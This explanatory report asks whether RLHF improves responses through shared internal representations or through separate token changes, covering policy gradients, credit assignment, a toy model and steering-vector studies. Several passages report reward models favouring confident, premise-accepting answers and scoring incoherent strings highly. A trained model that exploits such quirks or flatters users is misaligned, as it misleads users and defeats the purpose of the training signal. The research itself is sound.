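# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback improve whole responses through internal representations, or token by token?

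## How a language model is trained on human preferences, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare several responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with that network. Researchers applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions, and according to Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

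The score applies to a complete response, but the model produces that response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The only visible effect of training is a change in which tokens the model picks. Training might have changed something inside the model that shapes the whole response, or it might have changed a number of separate token choices. Telling these apart requires knowing something about how the model works and exactly what the training rewards.

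### From prompt to response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The response is all the text this loop produces.

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of several dozen layers. At each token position the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token itself. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and all the updates so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a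 score for each possible next token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves a lot of room for information beyond the current token.

Attention moves information only forwards, so the state at a position can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The end of a response can therefore depend on states that the model computed while processing the prompt. But the same model always computes the same states for the same text, so the question is whether training changed the states that a given text produces, or only changed which tokens end up in the text.

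An internal representation is a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) that carries information which later computation uses. The definition includes this use because simple classifiers, known as probes, can often recover information from activations even when the model's answers do not reflect it. In Laubrock's tests with negated statements, probes decoded whether a statement was true with accuracy at or near the maximum in every model, but several base models gave answers that made no use of this information.

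A feature is a property that the activations encode, such as "this text is in French". A direction is a line through the space of residual-stream vectors, and moving along it often corresponds to more or less of some feature. Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. They can test a direction by adding the same vector, called a steering vector, to the activations at every position in every prompt and observing the effect on the output.

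### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure used to train InstructGPT. The procedure starts with GPT-3, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them across roughly 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), involves no reward.

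For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs trained the reward model, a network that began as an SFT model and puts out one number in place of next-token scores. It rests on a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

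When two responses have equal scores r, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which makes the contractors' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The signal is also noisy. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. The reward model also returns a single number for the full text, which doesn't show how much each sentence contributed.

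In the last stage the model generates responses to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the model's weights to increase

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its token probabilities away from those of the SFT model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty is partly meant to keep responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. InstructGPT's final version also mixed in some ordinary text prediction to protect performance on standard benchmarks.

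A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio in the penalty is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the SFT model opens with a certain phrase 10% of the time and the trained model 60% of the time. The phrase then adds β · ln 6, about 1.8β, to the penalty for every response that opens with it. The reward doesn't split by token, and in the simplest form of the update, all of a response's tokens share one multiplier, the advantage (how much better the response scored than expected). The penalty also compares only outputs, so it doesn't directly limit changes to the activations. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* notes that models have enough parameters to change substantially while still satisfying the constraint on the data it covers.

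Much of the available evidence comes from two methods related to RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective as RLHF but drops the reward model and the generation loop. It trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to favor the preferred ones, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that on one summarization task, DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while PPO's won 57%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the generation loop but replaces the model of human preferences with a program that checks the answer, usually in mathematics or code. The reward therefore depends on whether the answer is correct, regardless of whether anyone would enjoy reading the response.

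### The two explanations

Take a model that raters reward for answering clearly, and a user who asks why salt melts ice.

On the first explanation, training produced a whole-output change, meaning a change in an internal representation that is used at many positions and improves the response as a whole. While processing the question, the model now computes a state that amounts to "explain this to a beginner", and it uses that state at later positions. This one state causes the response to define "freezing point" before relying on the term, keep its sentences short and stop once it has answered the question.

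The other explanation is that training produced token-local changes, which are changes in next-token probabilities at particular positions with no shared internal cause. For example, the model has become more likely to open with "In short," and more likely to continue a sentence with "because" than with "whereby". These adjustments are separate, so undoing one would leave the others in place.

The RLHF Book describes RLHF in terms of both responses and tokens. It contrasts SFT, "a per-token update", with RLHF, which works on the level of the response, and elsewhere it says that the RLHF stage "shifts parameters to make good tokens more likely". These descriptions are compatible because whole responses receive the score, while the model produces them token by token. Neither description establishes what training changes inside the model.

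Neither a shift in token probabilities nor a better overall response shows whether training changed the whole output or only particular tokens. A whole-output change can only appear through token probabilities, so some of them would shift in either case. A token-local change can also improve an entire response. If a response begins with "In short," even the untrained model may well continue with something short and plain, because text with that opening usually does. Training that changed only the first three tokens could therefore make a response better from start to finish. One way to test this is cross-sampling, which means generating with one model while taking the tokens at selected positions from another. If the SFT model writes an equally clear explanation after taking only the opening from the trained model, the opening explains the gain. If the trained model stays clear after a clumsy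 opening from the SFT model, something other than the opening is contributing to the clarity.

A mixture of the two is probably the sensible default expectation, so the question is how much of the improvement each kind of change accounts for.

### Reach, origin and meaning

The two explanations differ on whether one change acts across the response. People who discuss RLHF often confuse this question with two others.

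One of these is whether the representation is new or the base model already had it. Pretraining text includes school textbooks and patient answers on help forums, so a base model very plausibly has some representation of plain explanatory prose. Training on clarity might only make it active by default. Earlier work offers some support for the general idea that training reuses what a model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a finding by Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit (a set of components that jointly perform a task) for keeping track of entities, and one by Lee and colleagues that DPO routes around a pretrained ability and leaves it in place. Results like these don't establish how much of a response the training affects, since it can make an existing state govern every sentence or make an existing verbal habit more frequent at one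 position.

Laubrock's distinction between a representation and its readout adds a further complication, because training may leave a representation unchanged but change how later computation uses it. In the salt example, the base model might already represent that the reader is a beginner without using that information. If training makes computation throughout the response depend on it, the model represents nothing new, but the effects share a single cause. That makes the change closer to a whole-output change than to a set of word choices.

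The remaining question is whether the representation stands for quality or for something that tends to accompany it. Length is the best-documented case. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) examined their preference pairs for DPO and found that the preferred response was often much longer. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged, the gap was at least 538 tokens. Models trained on such data learned the length bias along with the intended signal and produced markedly longer responses, so the team removed chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. An internal state for "write at length" would influence the whole response, but it would be the wrong state for a user who wanted one sentence about salt.

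### Why a base model is the wrong baseline

Comparing a base model with its chat version doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chat version also goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RLHF, and SFT can itself teach a model to explain things clearly.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model in only 73%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rates to leads of about 1.7 and 1.0 points. This is a rough calculation that assumes leads can be added across models, but it suggests that about two fifths of the gain over GPT-3 came before reinforcement learning began.

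Modern recipes put even more stages between the base model and the chat model. Ettinger and colleagues published their full recipe, which turns Olmo 3 Base into Olmo 3 Instruct in four stages. The team first used SFT on long reasoning traces, because they found that this gave the chat model a better start. They then used a second round of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics and code. The scores below are from the last three stages.

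| Stage | Training data | AlpacaEval 2 (7B / 32B model) | MATH (7B / 32B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT for chat | about 2.15 million prompts with responses | 21.8 / 42.2 | 65.1 / 74.4 |
| DPO | about 260,000 preference pairs | 43.3 / 69.7 | 79.6 / 86.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | prompts in chat, mathematics and code | 40.9 / 59.8 | 87.3 / 93.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 is an automatic chat benchmark that corrects for length, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems. DPO roughly doubled the smaller model's chat score and the final stage lowered it slightly, while the mathematics score rose at both steps. Comparing only the first and last models would combine these changes into one difference. The team also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the late phase of base training, so a representation already present in Olmo 3 Base may come from instruction data.

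Changes inside a model that come from SFT can also be mistaken for effects of preference training. Laubrock asked models to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and found that post-trained models on average discriminated worse than their base models. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change occurred during SFT. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that SFT also moved the structures it measured farther from the base model than reinforcement learning did. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found few features specific to the trained model after reinforcement learning on answer correctness, but many after SFT. If that pattern holds for preference training, most of the difference between a chat model's activations and its base model's has little to do with preferences.

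The better comparison is between the SFT checkpoint and the checkpoint right after preference training. Several open model families allow this, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr among them. All four use DPO for the preference stage. Olmo 3's preferences come from models rather than people. Either the preferred response came from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model, or a GPT model acted as judge. Applying a result from these checkpoints to RLHF in the strict sense therefore requires assuming that two methods with the same objective on paper also change the same things inside the network.

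## What a single reward per response pushes the model to change

Averaged over many samples, a single score per response can push the model to change mainly one token or mainly something that all tokens share, depending on what determines the reward. The score carries no information about which words earned it, but mathematically this doesn't imply that the update favors response-level changes.

### From one score to many token updates

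A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts them to raise J, the average score of the responses that the model generates for a prompt x:

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y).

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and R(x, y) is the score. Training follows the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, so

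∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The algorithm can estimate this average by generating some responses and scoring them. As in the KL penalty, log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token. Subtracting a fixed number b from every score leaves the average unchanged, since the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1 and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero. This gives the policy gradient for a response-level reward:

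∇J = E[ A · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ], where A = R(x, y) − b.

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. A is the advantage, and b is usually an estimate of the average score for the prompt.

Because A multiplies the whole sum, the update pushes up every token of a response that scored above average and pushes down every token of one that scored below. In a good answer about salt and ice, the word "the" gets the same multiplier as the words that explain the freezing point. But the size of the push also depends on the token's probability p. The push on the token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is A · (1 − p). That is 0.5A for a token the model would have picked half the time and 0.01A for one it would have picked 99% of the time, so the update barely changes the logits of predictable tokens.

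A single sample therefore can't separate the words that helped from the words that were merely present, but the average over many samples can. Take one context and one possible next token v. The expected push on the logit of v is

π(v) · (Q(v) − V),

where V is the average final score of all responses that reach this context and Q(v) is the average for those that continue with v. The word "the" turns up in good and bad responses alike, so Q(v) is close to V and its pushes cancel out. If the model opens with a certain word 10% of the time, and responses with that opening score 0.5 points above average, the expected push is 0.05. On average, then, a response-level reward treats each token according to that token's own effect on the score, including any effect through the text that follows. The price of having only one score is noise, because the algorithm needs many samples before the cancellation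 works.

### What a value function changes

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, trace several kinds of instability in RLHF to this shared multiplier. They treat the score as a reward that arrives with the last token and is zero before it. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, also trains a value function, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the advantage at position t is roughly

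A_t ≈ R − V(s_t),

where s_t stands for the prompt and the text before position t. Chen and colleagues argue that when the value function is poor, its predictions are small compared with R, and most tokens in a response get advantages of the same sign. They add that the squared size of the update then grows at least in proportion to the response's length, under mild conditions, so long responses move the model more than short ones.

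Their assumption that V is small compared with R doesn't fit preference rewards well, because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. The conclusion also holds if V hardly changes over the response, because R − V(s_t) is then nearly the same at every position, whatever the scale.

When the value function V changes with the text, tokens in the same response can have advantages of different signs. Suppose V is 1.0 until the response makes a false claim at token 30, which lowers V to 0.2. The response later corrects itself and gets a final score of 0.8. The first 30 tokens then have an advantage of −0.2, and the tokens between the error and the correction have +0.6. Training therefore discourages the mistake and the tokens leading up to it, and encourages the recovery, even though the response received only one score. The 29 harmless tokens before the false claim still get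 the same penalty as the claim. Many PPO implementations reduce this problem by also taking into account the change in V from one token to the next, which is −0.8 at the false claim.

The KL penalty is the other signal that differs between tokens. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the reward at each position in a common PPO implementation. Each token's reward includes its own share of the penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. A change to the model that alters 100 token choices in order to improve one of them is therefore penalized for all 100.

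### Splitting the score among tokens

If noise is the main drawback of a single score, dividing the score among tokens before the update might help. Koo and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward model's score. Both methods mask parts of an input and fit a simple additive model to the results. They proved that dividing the reward according to such estimates leaves the best achievable policy unchanged, so the split affects the path and speed of training.

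They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its responses with the SFT model's. Ordinary PPO won 48.7% of the comparisons after correction for length. Splitting the reward raised this to about 54% with either method, and to 57.6% with LIME after tuning the balance between the split reward and the undivided one. The results were less consistent on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, where ordinary PPO won 57.6%, SHAP alone won 53.8%, and the tuned combinations won between 51.1% and 64.8%.

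Chen and colleagues doubt that finer credit is always better, because dividing a noisy score among tokens can turn its errors into strong training signals about particular words. Their method first splits the score among sentences, based on how the score changes when they delete single words, and then makes a limited adjustment within each sentence. They tested it with PPO on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and HH-RLHF. The two-step method reached the highest average reward, followed by adjusting credit only at the token level, splitting only by sentence, and using one score for the whole response. Token-level credit was more fragile, however, and became unstable early in training under aggressive settings. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the two-step method won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%, and the rest were ties.

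These gains suggest that ordinary RLHF leaves some useful token-level information unused. They don't show that ordinary RLHF improves responses token by token, because more accurate credit for each token would also reduce the noise in updates to a representation that many tokens share. Using this kind of training to test the two explanations would require deliberately changing the token-level rewards.

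### A toy model with one shared parameter

A small example, made up for this report, shows when a single score favors a shared change over a local one.

In a toy model, a response has 100 tokens, each either good or bad. The token at position i is good with probability σ(a + b_i), independently of the others. Raising a makes every token more likely to be good, which represents a whole-output change, while raising a single b_i affects only position i and represents a token-local change. All the parameters start at zero, so each token is initially good half the time. The shared parameter a works much like a steering vector, which researchers can also train directly on reward.

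Each token i has a value s_i, which is 0.5 if the token is good and −0.5 if it is bad, and S is the sum of all 100 values. The derivative of the response's log-probability is s_i with respect to the parameter b_i and S with respect to the parameter a. Multiplying these derivatives by the advantage gives the update from one sampled response.

Suppose first that the reward is the number of good tokens. The average reward is 50, so the advantage is the number of good tokens minus 50, which equals S. The sampled gradient on a is S², and its mean is 100 × 0.25 = 25. The sampled gradient on b_i is S · s_i, and its mean is only 0.25, because the other 99 tokens add noise that averages to zero.

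Now suppose the reward is 1 if the first token is good and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage is s_1. The gradient on b_1 is s_1², which equals 0.25 whether the token is good or bad. The gradient on a is s_1 · S, which also averages 0.25 but includes noise from the other 99 tokens, which don't affect the reward.

| Reward | Parameter | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | Mean divided by standard deviation |
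|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts good tokens | Shared (a) | 25 | 35.2 | 0.71 |
| Counts good tokens | Any one position (b_i) | 0.25 | 2.49 | 0.10 |
| Depends on the first token | First position (b_1) | 0.25 | 0 | no noise |
| Depends on the first token | Shared (a) | 0.25 | 2.49 | 0.10 |
| Depends on the first token | Any other position | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last column is the signal-to-noise ratio for a single response. Averaging over N responses multiplies this ratio by the square root of N. Under the counting reward, the signal therefore equals the noise after about two responses for the shared parameter, a, and after about 99 for each position's own parameter, b_i. A plain gradient step also changes the shared parameter 100 times as much as any b_i, so the shared parameter produces 99% of the change at every position.

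Under the one-token reward, the average gradients on a and b_1 are equal. A model that followed them exactly would raise both, and 99 irrelevant tokens would shift along with the relevant one. Noise counts against the shared change, as the table shows, and so does the KL penalty. When a token's probability is 50%, moving its logit by a small amount d adds about d²/8 to the KL divergence. Raising b_1 by d adds this amount once, while raising a by d adds it at all 100 positions, for a total of about 12.5d². Both changes improve the first token equally. With d = 0.5, which lifts a token's probability from 50% to 62%, the totals are about 0.03 for b_1 and 3.1 for a. Under the counting reward, raising a still adds the larger amount, but it improves every position.

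Most rewards presumably fall between these extremes. If k of the 100 tokens count toward the reward, the signal-to-noise ratio is √(k / (k + 98)) for the shared parameter and 1 / √(k − 1) for the parameter of each position that counts. The two ratios are equal at about k = 11, and the shared parameter has the clearer signal when k is larger. In a response of n tokens, they are equal at k = 1 + √(n − 1), which for 1,000 tokens is about 33, or 3% of the text. The KL penalty, however, favors changing only the positions that count. When 11 of 100 tokens count, a shared shift incurs about nine times the penalty of a shift at those 11 positions alone.

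The change that training favors therefore depends on how the reward is structured, even though the model receives one score per response in every version of the example.

### What the toy model leaves out

The hundredfold difference in step size assumes plain gradient ascent. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. By a rough calculation, under the counting reward Adam cuts the shared parameter's lead from 100 to 1 to about 6 to 1 with one response per update, and to about 1.4 to 1 with 100 responses, because noise matters less. Under the one-token reward, the average gradients are equal, but Adam gives the first token's own parameter a lead of about 10 to 1 with one response per update and 1.4 to 1 with 100. Each reward favors the same parameter at both batch sizes, but only modestly at the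 larger one.

The parameters b_i are a more serious simplification, because real networks have nothing like them. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can treat position 30 differently only by computing something different from the text there. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyzes how an update from one token in one context spreads to others. Tomihari calls the matrix that turns a context's final vector, or feature vector, into next-token logits the classifier. It has one row per vocabulary token. Rewarding a token changes its row, which changes the token's logit in every other context in proportion to how well the two contexts' feature vectors align.

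Tomihari measured that alignment between different samples and found an average of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Even the lowest values were positive. When alignment is positive, this part of the update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. Rewarding "because" in one sentence therefore makes "because" more likely in unrelated sentences too. This change affects the whole response without involving any representation of a property like clarity, and the toy model has no counterpart to it. Another part of the update acts through the layers that compute the feature vectors, and Tomihari finds it is needed to distinguish between contexts.

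A shared representation can also act selectively. For example, a representation of "explain this to a beginner" might affect only the places where the response introduces a technical term. If it shifted 11 relevant positions and left the other 89 alone, the changes would have a common internal cause without the KL penalty of changing all 100. The objection that shared changes incur a large KL penalty therefore applies fully only to changes as indiscriminate as the toy example's shared parameter.

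The independence of the tokens also matters, because in a real response an opening such as "In short," can improve much of what follows. That improvement contributes to the opening's gradient, as the formula with Q(v) and V implies. Similarly, in RLVR on mathematics, a checker may read only the final number, but most of the earlier reasoning affects whether that number is right, so the reward depends indirectly on many positions.

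Every token in the toy example starts at 50%, but many tokens in ordinary text are close to certain. For those tokens, p(1 − p), which sets both the average gradient and the KL divergence in the example, is far below 0.25. At 99% it is about 0.01. A real response of 100 tokens has fewer than 100 tokens where the model is uncertain, so it is better to count only those when calculating √n and the share of tokens that matter.

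### What preference rewards respond to

Determining whether a preference reward resembles the counting reward or the one-token reward requires evidence about reward models and the comparisons used to train them.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested responses just one token long. They had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as the full answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. A 2-billion-parameter model ranked words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and put slurs and words for violence at the bottom. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same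 developer ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code.

Common words also tended to score higher. This was statistically clear in eight of the ten models for this question, and in five after the team controlled for the words' positive or negative meaning. A reward model of this kind therefore gives somewhat higher scores to common words regardless of what the response says. But most of a token's score depends on the context. When the team asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings scored higher than words with positive ones, so the scores reflected how well each word answered the question.

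In a one-word answer, the token is the whole response, so such answers can't show whether a reward model judges long responses by a few tokens. To study longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to find high-scoring sequences. On the "greatest thing" question, the best single tokens for one small reward model scored about 4.6, and "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on each side scored 9.0. When the question no longer asked for one word, an ungrammatical string that ended in "Cheers friend!" scored 9.7. So a response can score high without being coherent, and small fragments such as formatting marks can add a lot to the score. The KL penalty would discourage a trained model from writing such strings, though the team notes that it remains unclear how these quirks and the penalty interact.

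In an earlier project, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) looked for the same sort of fragments in a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF, using sparse autoencoders at six of its layers. Features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while features for an exchange of thanks ("Thank you. No problem!") and for conceding that the user was right raised it. Removing the "I don't know" feature from the model's activations raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding the exchange of thanks to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score without making the answer more useful.

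One reader of the post counted web addresses in the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained one, against 199 in which only the preferred response did. The model had learned a real pattern but applied it crudely. Removing the features rarely closed the reward gap completely, so something else in the activations also mattered. Riggs examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, tested short prompts, and described the model as weak. The study is good evidence that an old reward model could respond strongly to local phrases, but weak evidence of how much of a modern reward model's behavior they explain.

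Work on entire datasets finds broader attributes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) converted each response in seven preference datasets into an embedding, a single vector that summarizes its meaning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings in each pair, asked a language model to describe the resulting features, and tested which features predicted the annotators' choices with length held constant. On average, about four features were active per pair. Predictions based on these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

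In comparisons from LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised the win rate by 7 points, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14. In Community Alignment, a dataset of responses written to reflect diverse values, giving concrete steps instead of abstract advice about mindset raised it by 17 points. Annotators' written reasons for their choices, which the method never used, matched at least one active feature in 60% of the cases checked, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

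Comparing two responses can also reward an attribute only if the responses differ in it. Movva and colleagues found that the responses in PRISM, which come from 21 models, differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model is prompted for four responses with different values, so the pairs differ more in content and less in style. Two datasets can therefore change a model in quite different ways even when their annotators get the same instructions.

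Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI translated reward models into written rubrics in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026). They trained a language model to write grading criteria and rewarded it when a second model using those criteria agreed with the reward model's preferences. For a reward model based on ordinary users, the best rubrics reached about 76% agreement on new pairs of responses. One of the highest-scoring rubrics gave most weight to relevance and concrete output such as lists, code or examples, and less to accuracy, tone and structure. It also described a preference for responses that accept the user's premise and sound confident. A rubric for a reward model based on experts put more weight on following instructions precisely and avoiding invented facts.

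Both methods are built in ways that favor descriptions of whole responses. An embedding compresses a full response into one vector, which makes it hard to notice that one phrase determined which response was preferred. A rubric has to use criteria that a language model can state and apply, so it would be unlikely to include a lower reward for the slash in web addresses. The part of the reward that these methods fail to predict could include many small effects of particular tokens, as well as noise. Movva and colleagues also measured correlations rather than causal effects, and excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. *RATE* measures causal effects by having a language model rewrite a response to change one attribute, such as sentiment or complexity, and comparing the reward before and after. Even a clear causal effect of sentiment wouldn't show how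 many words produced it.

That number is what matters in the toy model, and it differs widely between the attributes on these lists. A preference for concrete steps over abstract advice affects the choice of content in nearly every sentence. In a 500-token response, it could easily involve more than the 23 or so positions at which a shared change starts to have the clearer signal. Refusing a request had the larger effect on the win rate in LMArena, but the first few words of a response can determine whether it is a refusal. Formatting is harder to classify because a response with many headings and lists contains formatting marks throughout, but the model may well continue the pattern after the first heading without any further push from training.

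## The view that reward shifts one internal state used throughout the response

Many attributes that affect preference rewards, such as concrete advice or a confident tone, appear throughout a response. On the whole-output view, training increases the reward by shifting one internal state, which then affects every sentence. That state might represent a style, an aim or a persona (a consistent character the model writes as).

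The strongest case for this view comes from experiments that restrict what training can change. Researchers freeze all of a model's weights and train only a steering vector, which is added to the model's activations. The same vector is added throughout the response, so it can't encode one adjustment for the opening of a reply and another for the middle of a sentence. If training this vector raises reward as much as ordinary training does, the gain didn't require separate adjustments for separate tokens.

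Such experiments have worked very well in image models and fairly well in language models trained on mathematics. There is less evidence on human preferences for text.

### Three ways to find a vector

Xu, Wu and colleagues compare steering vectors with ordinary training in *Why Steering Works* (2026). Many parts of a network compute Wh + b, where h is the input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Changing W by ΔW adds ΔW · h to the result, so the effect differs between prompts and positions. A steering vector changes only b, so it adds the same amount whatever the input. LoRA, a common method that trains fewer parameters, falls in between because it changes the result only along a few directions, which are the same for every input, but the amount added along each direction depends on the input.

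The simplest way to get a steering vector is to run the original and the trained model on the same inputs and average the difference in their activations. Researchers can also fit a vector by gradient descent, adjusting it until the original model's outputs match those of the trained model. Both methods need a model that ordinary training has already improved. Researchers can instead start with a vector of zeros and train only that vector with reinforcement learning, which tests whether the reward alone is enough to find a useful shift.

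### Image models

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough test of this view. Diffusion transformers generate an image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over several dozen steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which specifies how to change the noisy image. The network represents each image patch and each prompt token with its own vector.

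The team used six public image models that others had trained with reinforcement learning, based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and FLUX.1-dev. Four were trained on PickScore or HPSv2.1, reward models built from human judgments of images, so their training resembled RLHF. The other two were trained on OCR, which checks whether the image contains the requested text, or GenEval, which checks whether it shows the requested objects in the right arrangement.

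For each model, the team fitted steering vectors s to minimize

E‖ v(base + s) − v(trained) ‖²,

where v is the predicted velocity for the same noisy image and prompt. The fit used no reward. The table gives the share of the trained model's reward gain that the vectors recovered on test prompts.

| Original model | Reward used in training | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
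| SD3.5-M | PickScore, no KL penalty | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |

Fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain, while averaged vectors recovered far less. For PickScore on SD3.5-M, the averaged vectors had nearly the right direction but produced too small a shift, and rescaling them closed more than half of the gap. On two video models, fitted vectors recovered 89.8% and 111.9% of the gain.

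The team then froze SD3.5-M and trained vectors from zero directly on reward. These vectors reached 103.6% of the PickScore gain from ordinary training and 104.6% of the OCR gain. In a study with 25 raters, people preferred images from the PickScore vectors to the original model's 62% of the time and to the fully trained model's 52% of the time, the latter statistically indistinguishable from a tie. So the PickScore gain was not just an artifact of the automatic scoring.

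The vectors are constant across prompts, positions and random starting noise, but SD3.5-M has 188 of them. They differ between layers, between image and prompt tokens, between early and late steps, and between the two passes the network makes at each step, one with the prompt and one without it. Together they contain about 289,000 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that produced the PickScore model. Using the same vectors for both passes and all steps reduced the PickScore gain from 1.47 points to 1.30. The trained model gained 1.61 points.

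To check whether constant vectors could imitate almost any kind of training, the team fitted vectors to models that had learned to draw six fictional people through supervised fine-tuning. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. The team made the same comparison for five of the six reward-trained image models and found no detectable advantage for the LoRAs. At least in image generation, reward training therefore seems easier to replace with a constant shift than training that teaches a model something new.

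### How one vector produces different improvements

The same vector could help a model write "OPEN" on one shop sign and "BAKERY" on another, even though the vector contains neither word. The frozen model already processes the prompt, and the vector can change how much the model uses that processing.

Meral and colleagues show how this works in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each token has a query, which describes what it looks for, and a key, which other tokens' queries match against. In SD3.5-M, an image patch divides its attention between the prompt and the other patches. Let m be the share that goes to the prompt. If every prompt key moves by the same vector δ, and nothing else changes, the new share m′ satisfies

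m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q · δ / √d),

where q is the patch's query and d is the number of entries in it. The shift δ is constant, but q depends on the patch and the prompt. Suppose two patches each give 20% of their attention to the prompt. If q · δ / √d is 1 for one patch and −1 for the other, their shares become about 40% and 8%. A constant shift can therefore make some patches rely more on the prompt, and what they take from it still depends on the words it contains. The formula is exact only under these simplified conditions, because the real model rescales its activations before attention.

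An intervention confirmed that this route matters. When image patches used the original model's prompt keys and values (the content that attention passes along), the fitted vectors kept only 20.5% of their OCR gain and 10.5% of their PickScore gain.

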